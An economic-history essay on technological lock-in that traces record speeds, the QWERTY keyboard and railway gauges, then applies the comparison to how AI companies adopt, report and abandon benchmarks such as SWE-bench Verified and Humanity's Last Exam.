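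But the installed base is only part of the explanation, because RCA had already sold a slower, long-playing record from 1931 to 1933, and it failed for technical reasons. According to microgroove.jp's *Things I learned on Phono EQ curves, Pt.11*, a 12-inch disc held up to 15 minutes a side, and a special player with a two-speed motor cost $249.50. The pickups of the time pressed on the record with a weight of 150 to 200 grams. Edward Wallerstein took charge of RCA's Victor division in July 1933. In *The Development of the LP* (1976), he recalled that the pickups cut through the vinyl compound after several plays. Complaints came in from all over the country, and he said his first act was to withdraw the discs.

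A successful long-playing record needed several improvements at once. Shellac records contained a mineral filler, and the size of its particles largely determined how much the surface hissed. Carson and colleagues explain that manufacturers could not leave the filler out, because without it the discs became extremely brittle and wore badly. Vinyl needed no filler and seldom broke, but it was too expensive for a disc that played for only four or five minutes. Fine grooves put more music on each ounce of vinyl, but they required a pickup light enough not to destroy them. The pickup on the first LP player pressed with a fifth of an ounce, or less than 6 grams.

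Factory equipment was a smaller obstacle. Wallerstein, who had by then moved to Columbia, says the company made LPs at its Connecticut plant with the same presses and plating facilities it had used for 78s.

### Columbia's long-playing record

Wallerstein became president of Columbia in January 1939 and soon started a joint research project with its parent company, the broadcaster CBS. In case the project succeeded, he had engineers record everything at 33⅓ rpm on 16-inch discs as well as at 78. The war interrupted the research. In 1946 the engineers demonstrated a record that ran for seven or eight minutes. Wallerstein told them it was not a long-playing record, and he said the same of one that ran for ten or twelve. When William Paley, the head of CBS, asked him what a long-playing record was, Wallerstein timed works in the classical repertory and answered that it needed 17 minutes a side,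 enough to fit about 90 per cent of them on one disc.

The engineers worked towards that playing time using an existing speed, 33⅓ rpm, which the film industry had introduced in the 1920s for discs that carried the sound for a reel of film. Biel says its engineers first learned that Victor could press discs no larger than 16 inches, and then looked for a speed at which the groove would not slow down so much between the edge and the centre that audiences would notice a change in the sound when the projectionist switched discs. Warren Rex Isom, whose gear theory of 78.26 rpm Biel also rejected, thought the engineers were mainly concerned with a minimum groove speed, but he based his calculation on a 20-inch disc.

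Whichever account is right, 33⅓ was a carefully engineered speed for a larger disc with wide grooves. The 12-inch LP, which had fine grooves, kept that speed partly because radio stations already had equipment for it and Columbia had nine years of recordings made at it. According to Biel, RCA's engineers scoffed at the result because an LP's inner grooves moved too slowly and its outer grooves moved so much faster.

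Columbia had considered tape and wire, but Wallerstein told reporters in 1948 that either would have tended to make people's existing equipment obsolete. With the LP, people could cheaply keep using most of their equipment. The radio manufacturer Philco made a small turntable with a light pickup that plugged into any radio or phonograph and used its amplifier and speaker. It cost $29.95. *Life* magazine calculated that Brahms's Fourth Symphony cost $7.25 on five shellac discs and $4.85 on one LP, a saving of $2.40. At that rate, the turntable paid for itself after thirteen symphonies. Columbia soon cut the price to $9.95, which was its own cost, and reduced that number to five.

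Like the sponsors that Liebowitz and Margolis described, Columbia gave up its profit on the player and made its money on records. It didn't fully own the technology, since there were no basic patents on the LP, but its stock of 33⅓ rpm masters gave it a lead. Its rivals had to copy much of their older catalogue from noisy shellac discs. Slate (2012) reports that Columbia had sold 1.25 million LPs by the end of 1948.

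### RCA's 45

Columbia showed the LP to RCA two months before the launch and offered a licence, but RCA declined. RCA released its own record the following spring. It was 6⅞ inches across and had a hole an inch and a half wide.

Carson and colleagues started from the record changer, the mechanism that drops the next disc from a stack. They wanted it to finish within one turn of the turntable. The quickest change they could manage took 1.2 seconds, which is one turn at 50 rpm, so they chose a speed below 50 to leave a margin. In tests, trained listeners began to hear distortion when it passed 10 per cent on the engineers' measure. With the new needle and a slightly lower recording level, the groove had to move at at least 11.5 inches per second to keep distortion within that limit. They allowed up to 275 grooves per inch and aimed for five minutes and 20 seconds a side, to match the playing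 time of a 12-inch 78.

These figures nearly determine the size of the disc. At 45 rpm, a groove 4.9 inches in diameter moves at 11.5 inches per second. A full side takes 240 turns, which occupy just under 0.9 inches of the radius, so the outermost groove must be about 6.6 inches in diameter. That fits on a 6⅞-inch disc with a little room to spare. By the same calculation, a disc turning at about 75 rpm could have held as much music, with no more distortion, in a diameter of 5.8 inches, though with little room for a label. The changer therefore ruled out a speed close to the old one, even though such a speed would have saved vinyl.

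Biel, by contrast, thinks the main aim was to keep the groove speed nearly constant across the side. On the finished record it falls by only about a quarter, from about 15.6 to 11.5 inches per second, compared with two thirds on a 12-inch 78. A narrow band of grooves far from the centre serves both purposes, so the finished disc can't show which one came first. Biel has RCA's ledger sheets for the project, which show 6½-inch discs at 40 rpm in 1942 and a change to 45 rpm, on 7-inch discs, in June 1943. RCA had therefore worked out the 45 rpm format years before anyone there saw an LP. Wallerstein suspected that it was a discarded idea revived to answer Columbia, and the timing suggests that he was at least half right.

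RCA justified the short playing time with a survey of its catalogue. Pieces of up to five minutes and 20 seconds accounted for 96 per cent of the company's record sales. The evidence was partly circular, because musicians had spent decades fitting popular music onto one side of a 78. But the survey was as accurate about the records people were buying as Wallerstein's figure of 17 minutes was about the classical repertory.

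### Three speeds at once

In early 1949 buyers faced three speeds. One retailer told *The New York Times* that the public was "just disgusted", and a reader wrote to the paper calling for the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, to intervene. Record companies struggled to decide which format to adopt. Mercury chose the LP in January and Capitol chose the 45 in February. According to microgroove.jp's *Things I learned on Phono EQ curves, Pt.14*, Columbia, RCA and Decca tried to negotiate a settlement, but the talks collapsed in July. Decca then chose the LP, and in August Capitol became the first label to issue records at all three speeds.

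RCA gave in on classical music first, announcing its own LPs in January 1950. Wallerstein, its chief competitor, said it had lost $4.5 million by then. Columbia began issuing 45s that August. The LP became the format for albums and the 45 for singles. By the mid-1950s, RCA had largely stopped trying to sell long works as boxes of 45s.

Singles might have gone to 33⅓ rpm as well. Columbia announced a 7-inch disc at that speed the day before RCA demonstrated the 45. It played on the same machines as an LP, but it had disappeared by about 1951. Peter Goldmark, who supervised the LP project for CBS, later said he had such a disc in his pocket at a meeting before the LP came out, but a colleague forbade him to show it. Wallerstein had wanted to wait a year and develop a small record for popular music, but Paley wanted to launch at once. Goldmark and Wallerstein both believed the delay in releasing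 a small disc had cost Columbia the market for singles. They may be right, although RCA also had a fast record changer and a very large advertising budget.

The division also affected the music. According to the Library of Congress (2019), bands began to plan whole LPs around a common theme, and the album is still the standard form of commercial release.

### Turntables with several speeds

Philco's attachment was a simple converter that let a household keep its 78s and its amplifier while starting to collect LPs. Philco also sold larger models with separate arms for the two kinds of record. RCA told radio stations in an advertisement in Broadcasting (1949) that they could expect a kit to adapt their turntables to 45 rpm.

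Combining all three speeds in one changer looked harder, and Television Digest (1949) said in January that manufacturers could not very well do it. RCA itself later brought out an "all-speed" changer, described in its house magazine, Radio Age. One arm carried two needle points, a thick one for 78s and a fine one for both the LP and the 45, which had nearly the same groove. Converting the groove was thus more trouble than converting the speed.

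Converters made it cheap to switch from 78s and removed the pressure to choose a single successor, so several standards could survive, as Auriol and Benaim's model predicts for music players. The old records kept their value. Columbia and RCA continued to make 78s during the contest, and most American labels stopped issuing new ones only in 1956 or 1957, about nine years after the LP appeared.

### What kind of precedent 78 rpm sets

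Such turnover was normal in the music business. *From the Phonograph to the Internet*, a business-history paper by Bakker, compares successful and failed standards since 1877 and finds that a recorded-music standard "hardly enjoyed more than ten years of hegemony". Bakker infers that lock-in need not lead to market failure in the long run. The ten-year figure depends on what counts as hegemony. The 78 was the main American format for about twenty years, even counting only from when its speed had settled, and Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, put the LP's life at thirty years or more in an interview published by Columbia University Libraries (2006). Still, no format kept its position indefinitely.

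The five questions for a suspected case of lock-in have mixed answers for 78 rpm. The first three answers are that the speed was arbitrary within a workable range, that 80 rpm was a viable alternative, and that later companies most likely adopted 78 because owners had set their machines to it.

It is harder to show that settling on 78 rpm harmed listeners. The speed was almost no worse for them than 80 or 76 rpm would have been. The LP was much better, since a symphony on 78s broke off every four minutes or so, but it was not available for most of the 78's life. RCA said that it had perfected its first model of the 45 system by 1942. Allowing for the war, buyers may have waited about three years longer than they needed to, probably as much because RCA was comfortable in a healthy market as because anyone was attached to 78 rpm.

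78s persisted even though everyone who owned a symphony on them knew their faults. Carson and colleagues wrote that a major change to an established system is justified only if the result comes reasonably close to the ideal. By that standard, a slightly better speed would never have displaced 78 rpm. People switched when they could get a whole symphony on one disc, with less noise and for less money.

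The 78 rpm record is therefore a precedent for mild lock-in. An arbitrary speed became standard, did limited harm and was replaced when something much better arrived. Conditions for replacing it were unusually favourable. Buyers could hear the improvement within a few minutes, a cheap attachment let them keep their old records, and a large company stood to profit from persuading them to switch. A standard whose faults are hard to notice, or which no one would profit from replacing, could last much longer.

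## The typewriter keyboard and the railway gauge

Economic historians have argued far more about the QWERTY keyboard and the railway gauge (the distance between the rails) than about record speed. QWERTY is the more famous example of lock-in, but there is much better evidence of lock-in for the gauge.

### How QWERTY spread

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. On his machine, each key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, out of the typist's sight. If a bar stuck there, every later stroke printed the same letter again, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. According to David, Sholes spent about six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce these jams. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and made the last few changes to the layout.

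The layout suited that machine very well. Neighbouring typebars were the most likely to clash, and QWERTY rarely required a typist to strike two neighbours in a row. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that this would happen 146 times in copying 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. With the Dvorak keyboard, a 1930s layout that is supposed to be faster, it would happen 2,358 times. They also read about 600 letters and other papers from Sholes's circle, and found that the inventors repeatedly discussed typing speed. This is evidence against the popular story that they designed QWERTY to slow typists down.

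The original reason for the layout soon weakened. By the 1880s some rival machines had no typebars, and two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard. Its main row held ten letters, enough to spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Later typebar machines could still jam, but they did so where the bars met the paper, so it no longer mattered much which bars were neighbours. Yet the American industry was settling on QWERTY in the mid-1890s.

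David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which instructors adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Until then QWERTY had only a small lead, since the United States had hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the beginning of the decade. Once schools were training QWERTY typists, offices had a reason to buy QWERTY machines, which gave new learners a reason to study that layout. Few employers would pay to teach a different one, because a trained typist could take the skill to another firm. Typists could not easily change their habits, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

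### The case for Dvorak

David also called QWERTY "the wrong system". His evidence was the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had designed with a colleague to make typing faster and less tiring. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They describe their search for the Navy report in *Typing Errors*, a later article in the magazine *Reason*. The Navy's library and the National Archives did not have it. Liebowitz and Margolis finally found a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

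The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. A second group of 18 practised on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent from a starting speed of 29. But the experimenters compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. This counted some of the QWERTY group's early improvement as part of its starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests, by itself, cut the measured gain on QWERTY by almost half. The Navy's report does not explain how the typists were chosen.

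Dvorak owned the patent and was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies during the war. A later investigator, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had conducted the experiment. This does not prove the result false, but a payback period of ten days would have meant an annual return of about 2,200 per cent, and it is hard to believe that every employer with a large typing pool would have turned that down.

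Strong ran his own test for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they needed well over 25 days to get back to their old speeds. He then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded in 1956 that retraining would never pay for itself, and the government kept QWERTY.

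Strong's study is better than the Navy's, but it was small, and Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, notes that even Liebowitz and Margolis don't consider it faultless. Strong also tested only whether experienced QWERTY typists should switch, which is a narrower question than people often suppose, and David would have expected switching to be expensive for them. A fair test of the layouts themselves would start with beginners or control for experience.

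*How Bad Is QWERTY, Really*, a review of typing research, describes a 2014 study in which a researcher named Cho tried the second approach. Cho had 15 people type gibberish that made their fingers move as they would for ordinary words on a Dvorak keyboard, and gibberish that did the same for QWERTY. The review reports that 12 of the 15 were faster with the Dvorak movements, by around 5 per cent on average. That is close to the results of older ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis, which put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman has put it at about 10 per cent.

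Liebowitz and Margolis treat an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent as no clear advantage. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, objects that in an ordinary competitive market an edge of that size should be enough to win, unless something prevents it. Whether he is right depends on who is choosing. A professional who types for six hours a day and becomes 5 per cent faster saves about 17 minutes a day. If retraining takes 100 hours, roughly what Strong's typists needed just to regain their old speed, the typist needs about 350 working days to recover the time, and many employers would reasonably decline. A beginner has nothing to unlearn, so 5 per cent would be worth having if the offices that were hiring owned Dvorak machines.

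Time reported that buyers had bought only 1,000 Dvorak typewriters, although most manufacturers offered them. It had earlier reported that manufacturers hesitated to put the layout on the general market because millions of typists had already trained on QWERTY. This is good evidence that increasing returns helped keep QWERTY in place, and it does not depend on the Navy's figures.

### What the QWERTY dispute leaves open

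Neither side has shown why QWERTY won in the first place. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute a popular story that it won because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, won a contest on a Remington in Cincinnati in July 1888. They found reports of many other contests in *The New York Times*, some of them won by typists on rival machines. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard, and a blindfolded companion typed 129 words a minute on the same make.

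Puffert points out that David's argument rested on typing schools and manuals teaching touch typing for QWERTY first, not on the result of one contest. The blindfolded Caligraph typist shows that people could learn the skill on another layout, but one performer is not evidence of what the schools were teaching. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that manufacturers could have trained typists themselves when they sold machines to new offices, and that manufacturers were still running placement services for typists in 1923. They give no evidence that makers of rival keyboards offered such training in the 1890s. Someone would have to find out how much of the teaching was done by manufacturers and how much by independent schools.

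David's case also has a gap. The experiments compare QWERTY with Dvorak, which did not exist when the industry was choosing a keyboard. The alternative available in the 1890s was the Ideal keyboard, and counting the words its main row can spell is a poor substitute for a speed test. According to Lewin, David later said he had meant the article as an illustration, not an accurate historical record. This defence is awkward because the article opens by promising a true story.

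Liebowitz and Margolis also note that QWERTY spread, with small changes, to nearly every country with a similar alphabet, where they argue its American head start should have counted for less. But these countries did not choose independently. Galbraith and Kay mention the Adler typewriter, which went on sale in France in 1898. According to a 1901 description, it had a QWERTY keyboard. By 1911 it had the French AZERTY variant, though nobody has found a record of why.

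Kay has drawn opposite conclusions from much the same finding. In 2011 he took the layout's near-perfect fit to Sholes's machine as strong support for David, because it showed that the circumstances of the 1870s had shaped a keyboard people still use. In 2025 he and Galbraith took the same fit as a reason to stop calling QWERTY a case of path dependence, because its designers had chosen it skilfully. The earlier reading is more convincing because, however skilfully the layout was designed, it has remained in use after the typebars of 1873 disappeared.

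Galbraith and Kay's better argument is that any computer user can now change the layout in software, yet hardly anyone does. They also found that QWERTY makes good use of alternating hands, which speeds typing, although they checked only the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common three-letter groups. In a 2009 laboratory experiment, the economists Hossain and Morgan found no groups of buyers who got stuck with an inferior product, as Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts. A laboratory can't easily reproduce years of practice at a keyboard, so the behaviour of computer users is better evidence. QWERTY is probably a little slower than the best alternatives, but there is little sign that it does much harm.

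### Stephenson's gauge

More than half of the world's railway routes have a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with this gauge on horse-drawn coal tramways serving a few mines near Newcastle. When he built steam railways, he kept the same width. His Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines in Britain, continental Europe and North America.

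The engineers who competed with Stephenson for the Liverpool contract proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert thinks the world's railways would have developed differently if they had won, or if Stephenson had learned his trade on almost any other tramway. So there was a real alternative, and the choice had little to do with the needs of a steam railway.

By the late 1830s locomotive builders were finding the gauge too narrow to fit a powerful, easily maintained engine between the wheels. Some civil engineers also expected a broader track to offer more capacity, higher speeds and a more comfortable ride. Several regions that were just getting railways chose broader gauges. Better locomotive designs soon removed much of the advantage, and by the 1860s some engineers wanted narrower track instead, because it could follow sharper curves and needed fewer bridges and tunnels in rough country.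 Still, engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge than Stephenson's, and many would choose one today if they were starting again.

The gauge of the early railways outlasted their rails and wagons, none of which is still in use, because railways replaced track and wagons piecemeal. The gauge also spread, because a new railway nearly always adopted the gauge of the line it connected to, even when its engineers preferred another.

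Railway gauges are stronger evidence that early choices persist than anything produced for QWERTY, because the same process ran in many regions with different starting gauges. Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, traces the regional gauges of Britain, continental Europe, North America and Australia to chance early events that later railways reinforced. A region usually followed its first line, whether that was broad or narrow. Wherever a country has since settled on a single gauge, it has been one of the earliest ones. If one width had won on merit, the regions should have drifted towards it whatever they started with.

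The greater cost came from the mixture of widths. Six gauges were in wide use in North America by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina each still have three. Early builders mostly served local traffic and did not foresee that their lines would one day meet. Puffert's *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* describes the remaining breaks of gauge, where one width meets another, as expensive burdens on commerce.

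### The conversion of 1886

Most railways in the American South had a gauge of 5 feet. Where they met the northern network, workers had to move the freight into other wagons or fit the wagons with different wheels. *The Ties that Bind* (Gross, 2017) describes how the southern companies converted 13,000 miles of track on 31 May and 1 June 1886. They chose 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough to Stephenson's gauge for the same trains to use both. The new gauge was only three inches narrower than the old one, so crews could convert a line by moving one rail inwards. Widening the track would have been harder, because bridges, tunnels and sleepers built for a narrow track may not have room for a broad one.

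No single company could sensibly have changed its gauge first, because it would have cut itself off from its southern neighbours. The railways were able to change together because they already cooperated on freight rates through a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, used records of freight on individual routes and found that a large share of the traffic then moved from steamships to railways, especially on shorter routes. Total shipments and prices on these routes did not change.

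The railway companies that paid for the gauge conversion gained from it. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, the Cato Institute's summary of Gross's research, reports that share prices at the time suggest investors expected a windfall, especially for the railways where the gauge breaks had been. Customers got a through service but no lower rates, probably because the companies' cartel kept rates up. Gross uses a model to argue that the cartel may have made the conversion possible. The argument is plausible, though railways elsewhere in North America also standardised, through mergers and cooperation between independent companies.

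The conversion shows that a locked-in standard can change across thousands of miles of track almost overnight when the gain is large and one body can organise the move. But the southern railways were giving up a regional gauge to join a bigger network. The gauge they adopted was essentially Stephenson's, so the change strengthened a standard that engineers had been complaining about for fifty years.

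Even railways that can coordinate may find it too expensive to change gauge. Spain has a broader gauge than France, and the difference has become more of a nuisance as trade with the rest of Europe has grown. By the time the benefit of a common gauge was obvious, Spain had already built a large network. Puffert reports an estimate of $5 billion for converting it, and that cost has prevented the change.

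### The cost of running two standards at once

Turntables with several speeds let record buyers leave 78 rpm whenever they liked, without a cartel to coordinate the change. On railways, however, moving freight from one gauge to another costs money every time. A company that adopted a better gauge on its own would pay that cost at every junction with its neighbours until they switched too.

Keyboards fall between the two. A letter typed on a Dvorak machine looks the same as one typed on QWERTY, so two offices can exchange letters whichever layouts they use. But a typist who changes jobs or sits down at a colleague's desk may face an unfamiliar layout. In the 1930s, resoldering a typewriter for a different layout cost about $5, and an office with both kinds of typist needed both kinds of machine. Computer users can switch layouts in the settings, so the main obstacle left is the time it takes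 to learn a new one. The reviewer who described Cho's experiment took about two weeks to regain full speed after switching to Colemak, a newer layout, and still had no trouble using QWERTY on a phone.

As switching layouts has become easier, the argument that QWERTY traps its users has weakened. Typists in 1940 could say that no office would have the right machine for them. Most people today could try another layout and easily switch back, but they evidently don't expect enough benefit to bother.

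A high cost of running two standards stops anyone from abandoning a shared standard on their own, but it also gives everyone a reason to agree on one. The southern railways converted because freight kept stopping where the gauge changed. Once they shared a gauge with the rest of the country, that reason was gone, and any move to a broader track would have brought those stops back during the conversion. Many railway engineers still think Stephenson's gauge is too narrow, but they do not think a better one would be worth the cost of converting.

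## The benchmarks AI companies choose to report

An AI company that prefers a new benchmark can run its model on both the new and old benchmarks and publish both scores. Benchmarks should therefore be much easier to abandon than a railway gauge, and AI companies do replace them quickly, though often with much the same kind of test.

### How a benchmark works

A benchmark gives a score for an ability that nobody can measure directly, such as reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent the ability of interest. One of its examples is GSM8K, which is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve primary-school maths word problems. The metric is exact match, so a response counts only if it is the same as the official answer. The headline score is the percentage of problems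 the model gets right.

Readers can learn very little from a score of 60 per cent on a brand-new benchmark. When other companies have already reported scores on a benchmark, readers can see whether 60 per cent beats last year's models and this year's rivals. Each published score therefore makes the benchmark more useful to the next company, an example of increasing returns to adoption. A company that switches to a new benchmark has to run older models on it too, including its competitors' models, or report its score without earlier ones for comparison.

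Some benchmark makers want this kind of concentration. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium hoped that their test, Humanity's Last Exam, would give scientists and policymakers a "common reference point" (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026).

Researchers were already concentrating on a few datasets before companies began to dominate the field. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that between 2015 and 2020, machine-learning researchers working on the same task increasingly used the same few datasets, and that researchers across the field favoured datasets from a small number of elite institutions. Increasing returns would produce this pattern, although good datasets would also attract users on merit.

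### What companies reported in 2025

AI companies now present most of their results in press releases and blog posts. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The announcements mentioned 231 different benchmarks, although 27 releases mentioned none.

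Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2 per cent) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 of them appeared in just one release. About 17 benchmarks appeared in releases from six or more developers. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school pupils, which appeared in 46.8 per cent of releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5 per cent and the fifteenth in 16 per cent.

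No benchmark in 2025 was nearly as dominant as 78 rpm was among records in the 1930s. Baack and colleagues worry instead that readers cannot compare two models whose makers report different tests. They think companies choose benchmarks that make their models look good. Developers helped make 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, and OpenAI alone had made ten of the ones it reported. But some of the variety exists because the sample includes models for images, audio and video as well as text. Companies also run many tests that they leave out of their announcements, so an unreported benchmark may still be in use.

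Most of the benchmarks were also new. About 71.9 per cent had come out within about three years, including 31.6 per cent in 2024 and 28.1 per cent in 2025. These figures suggest rapid turnover but may overstate it, because they count new editions as new benchmarks. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, both among the five most popular benchmarks, use different problems from the same competition. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice test of subjects from law to physics, and offers more wrong answers per question. A single year of data also cannot show how quickly companies drop the benchmarks they adopt.

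Companies did not agree on what the popular tests measured. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a programming test, but only 53.7 per cent of the releases that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". GPQA Diamond, the second most popular benchmark, is used even further from its original purpose. Its difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics were written for experiments on how people can check answers that they could not have worked out themselves. Like Stephenson's gauge, it was a reasonable choice for its first purpose but was later adopted for another, and companies now use it as a general measure of scientific ability.

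### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

The maker of one popular programming benchmark rejected it 18 months after launching it. The benchmark began as SWE-bench, which researchers released in 2023. Each task is based on a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, and has to change the code to fix the problem. It cannot see the tests used to grade its work. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass, and are rerun to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

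OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company wanted a cleaner version of SWE-bench because the hidden tests often demanded things that the issue report did not mention. In one task, the model had to add a warning message with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion it could not see. OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 from the rest and released them on 13 August 2024.

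GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored at best 16 per cent on the original version and 33.2 per cent on the new one. Some of the improvement came from the new version having fewer long tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the developers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

Baack and colleagues rank SWE-bench Verified seventh in popularity for 2025, and fourth among models whose developers do not release the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They also call it by far the most widely adopted benchmark published in 2025, but it came out in 2024. The mistake may come from OpenAI's launch page, which notes an update in February 2025. Correcting it changes the share of benchmarks from 2025 by less than half a percentage point and makes Humanity's Last Exam the most widely adopted benchmark published that year.

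By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit, prompted by the remaining failures, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description does not mention. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

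The engineers therefore found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the leading model's. But models were solving some of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning contained a memorised detail of a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that detail, but the task description did not.

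OpenAI then tested whether models from three companies had been trained on the answers. It used GPT-5 to prompt each model for up to 15 turns, trying to elicit memorized material. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. The test did not measure how many points each model gained from memorization, but a lead of one or two points had become hard to interpret. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

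OpenAI had warned in its launch announcement that large models' training data probably already included the tasks, because they came from public code. Developers used the benchmark anyway, and for a while it separated strong models from weak ones well. Memorization became a pressing problem only when the scores bunched together near the top.

Leaving the benchmark was easy for OpenAI. It needed no agreement like the one between the southern railways, and it could point other developers to a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. Other users did not have to leave at the same time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, but still reports scores on 484 of its 500 tasks.

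### Why companies leave a benchmark

A benchmark is saturated when leading models all score so high, say 95 per cent, that it no longer separates them. A company with a better model cannot show its advantage on that benchmark, so it gains by adding a harder one even if no other company does, which is the opposite of lock-in.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers, selected those in wide use, and added others to fill gaps, ending up with 60 text-only benchmarks. For each one, they took the top five models' scores and tested whether the difference between the first and the fifth was larger than chance would produce.

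If the first model scores *a* and the fifth scores *b*, both written as fractions, on a benchmark with *n* questions, the expected error in the gap between them is √([*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / *n*). Dividing the gap by this error gives *R*, and their saturation index is e^(−*R*²). The index is 1 when the top models are tied and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The table applies the index to two imaginary benchmarks on which the first model scores 95 per cent and the fifth scores 90.

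| Number of questions | Expected error in the gap | Gap divided by error | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16.6 points | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 2,500 | 5.2 points | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant, although age was one of the more consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues considered many factors together.

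The figure of 29 is less certain than it looks. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions, where the usual formula for statistical error uses the number itself, so it treats a test of 2,500 questions as if it had 50. With the usual formula, the five-point gap in the bottom row would be nearly seven times the expected error, and the benchmark would not be called saturated. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because a few huge benchmarks would otherwise have distorted the results. When they tried the usual formula, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3 per cent of them stayed in the same band on a five-band scale from very low saturation to very high. It is safer to conclude that many popular benchmarks are losing their ability to separate the best models than that exactly half have lost it.

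Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference to saturation, although only eight of the 60 benchmarks did so. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of the formula used to measure saturation, as the table shows. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than those written by crowds of paid or volunteer contributors, but the crowdsourced ones were also older. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. They add that saturation can be good news, since the models may have mastered the task.

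### Errors that did not drive users away

Companies have less reason to drop a benchmark that contains wrong answers, as long as it still separates their models. Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest example. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in January 2025 because leading models were scoring above 90 per cent on MMLU. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, and 41 per cent of the questions are in mathematics.

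The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for questions that the best models of the time could not answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, producing about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, and human reviewers reduced these to the final set. The resulting test was very hard, and GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent. But the procedure also favoured mistakes, because if a contributor supplied a wrong answer, a model that answered correctly would appear to have failed, and the question would go through to the reviewers.

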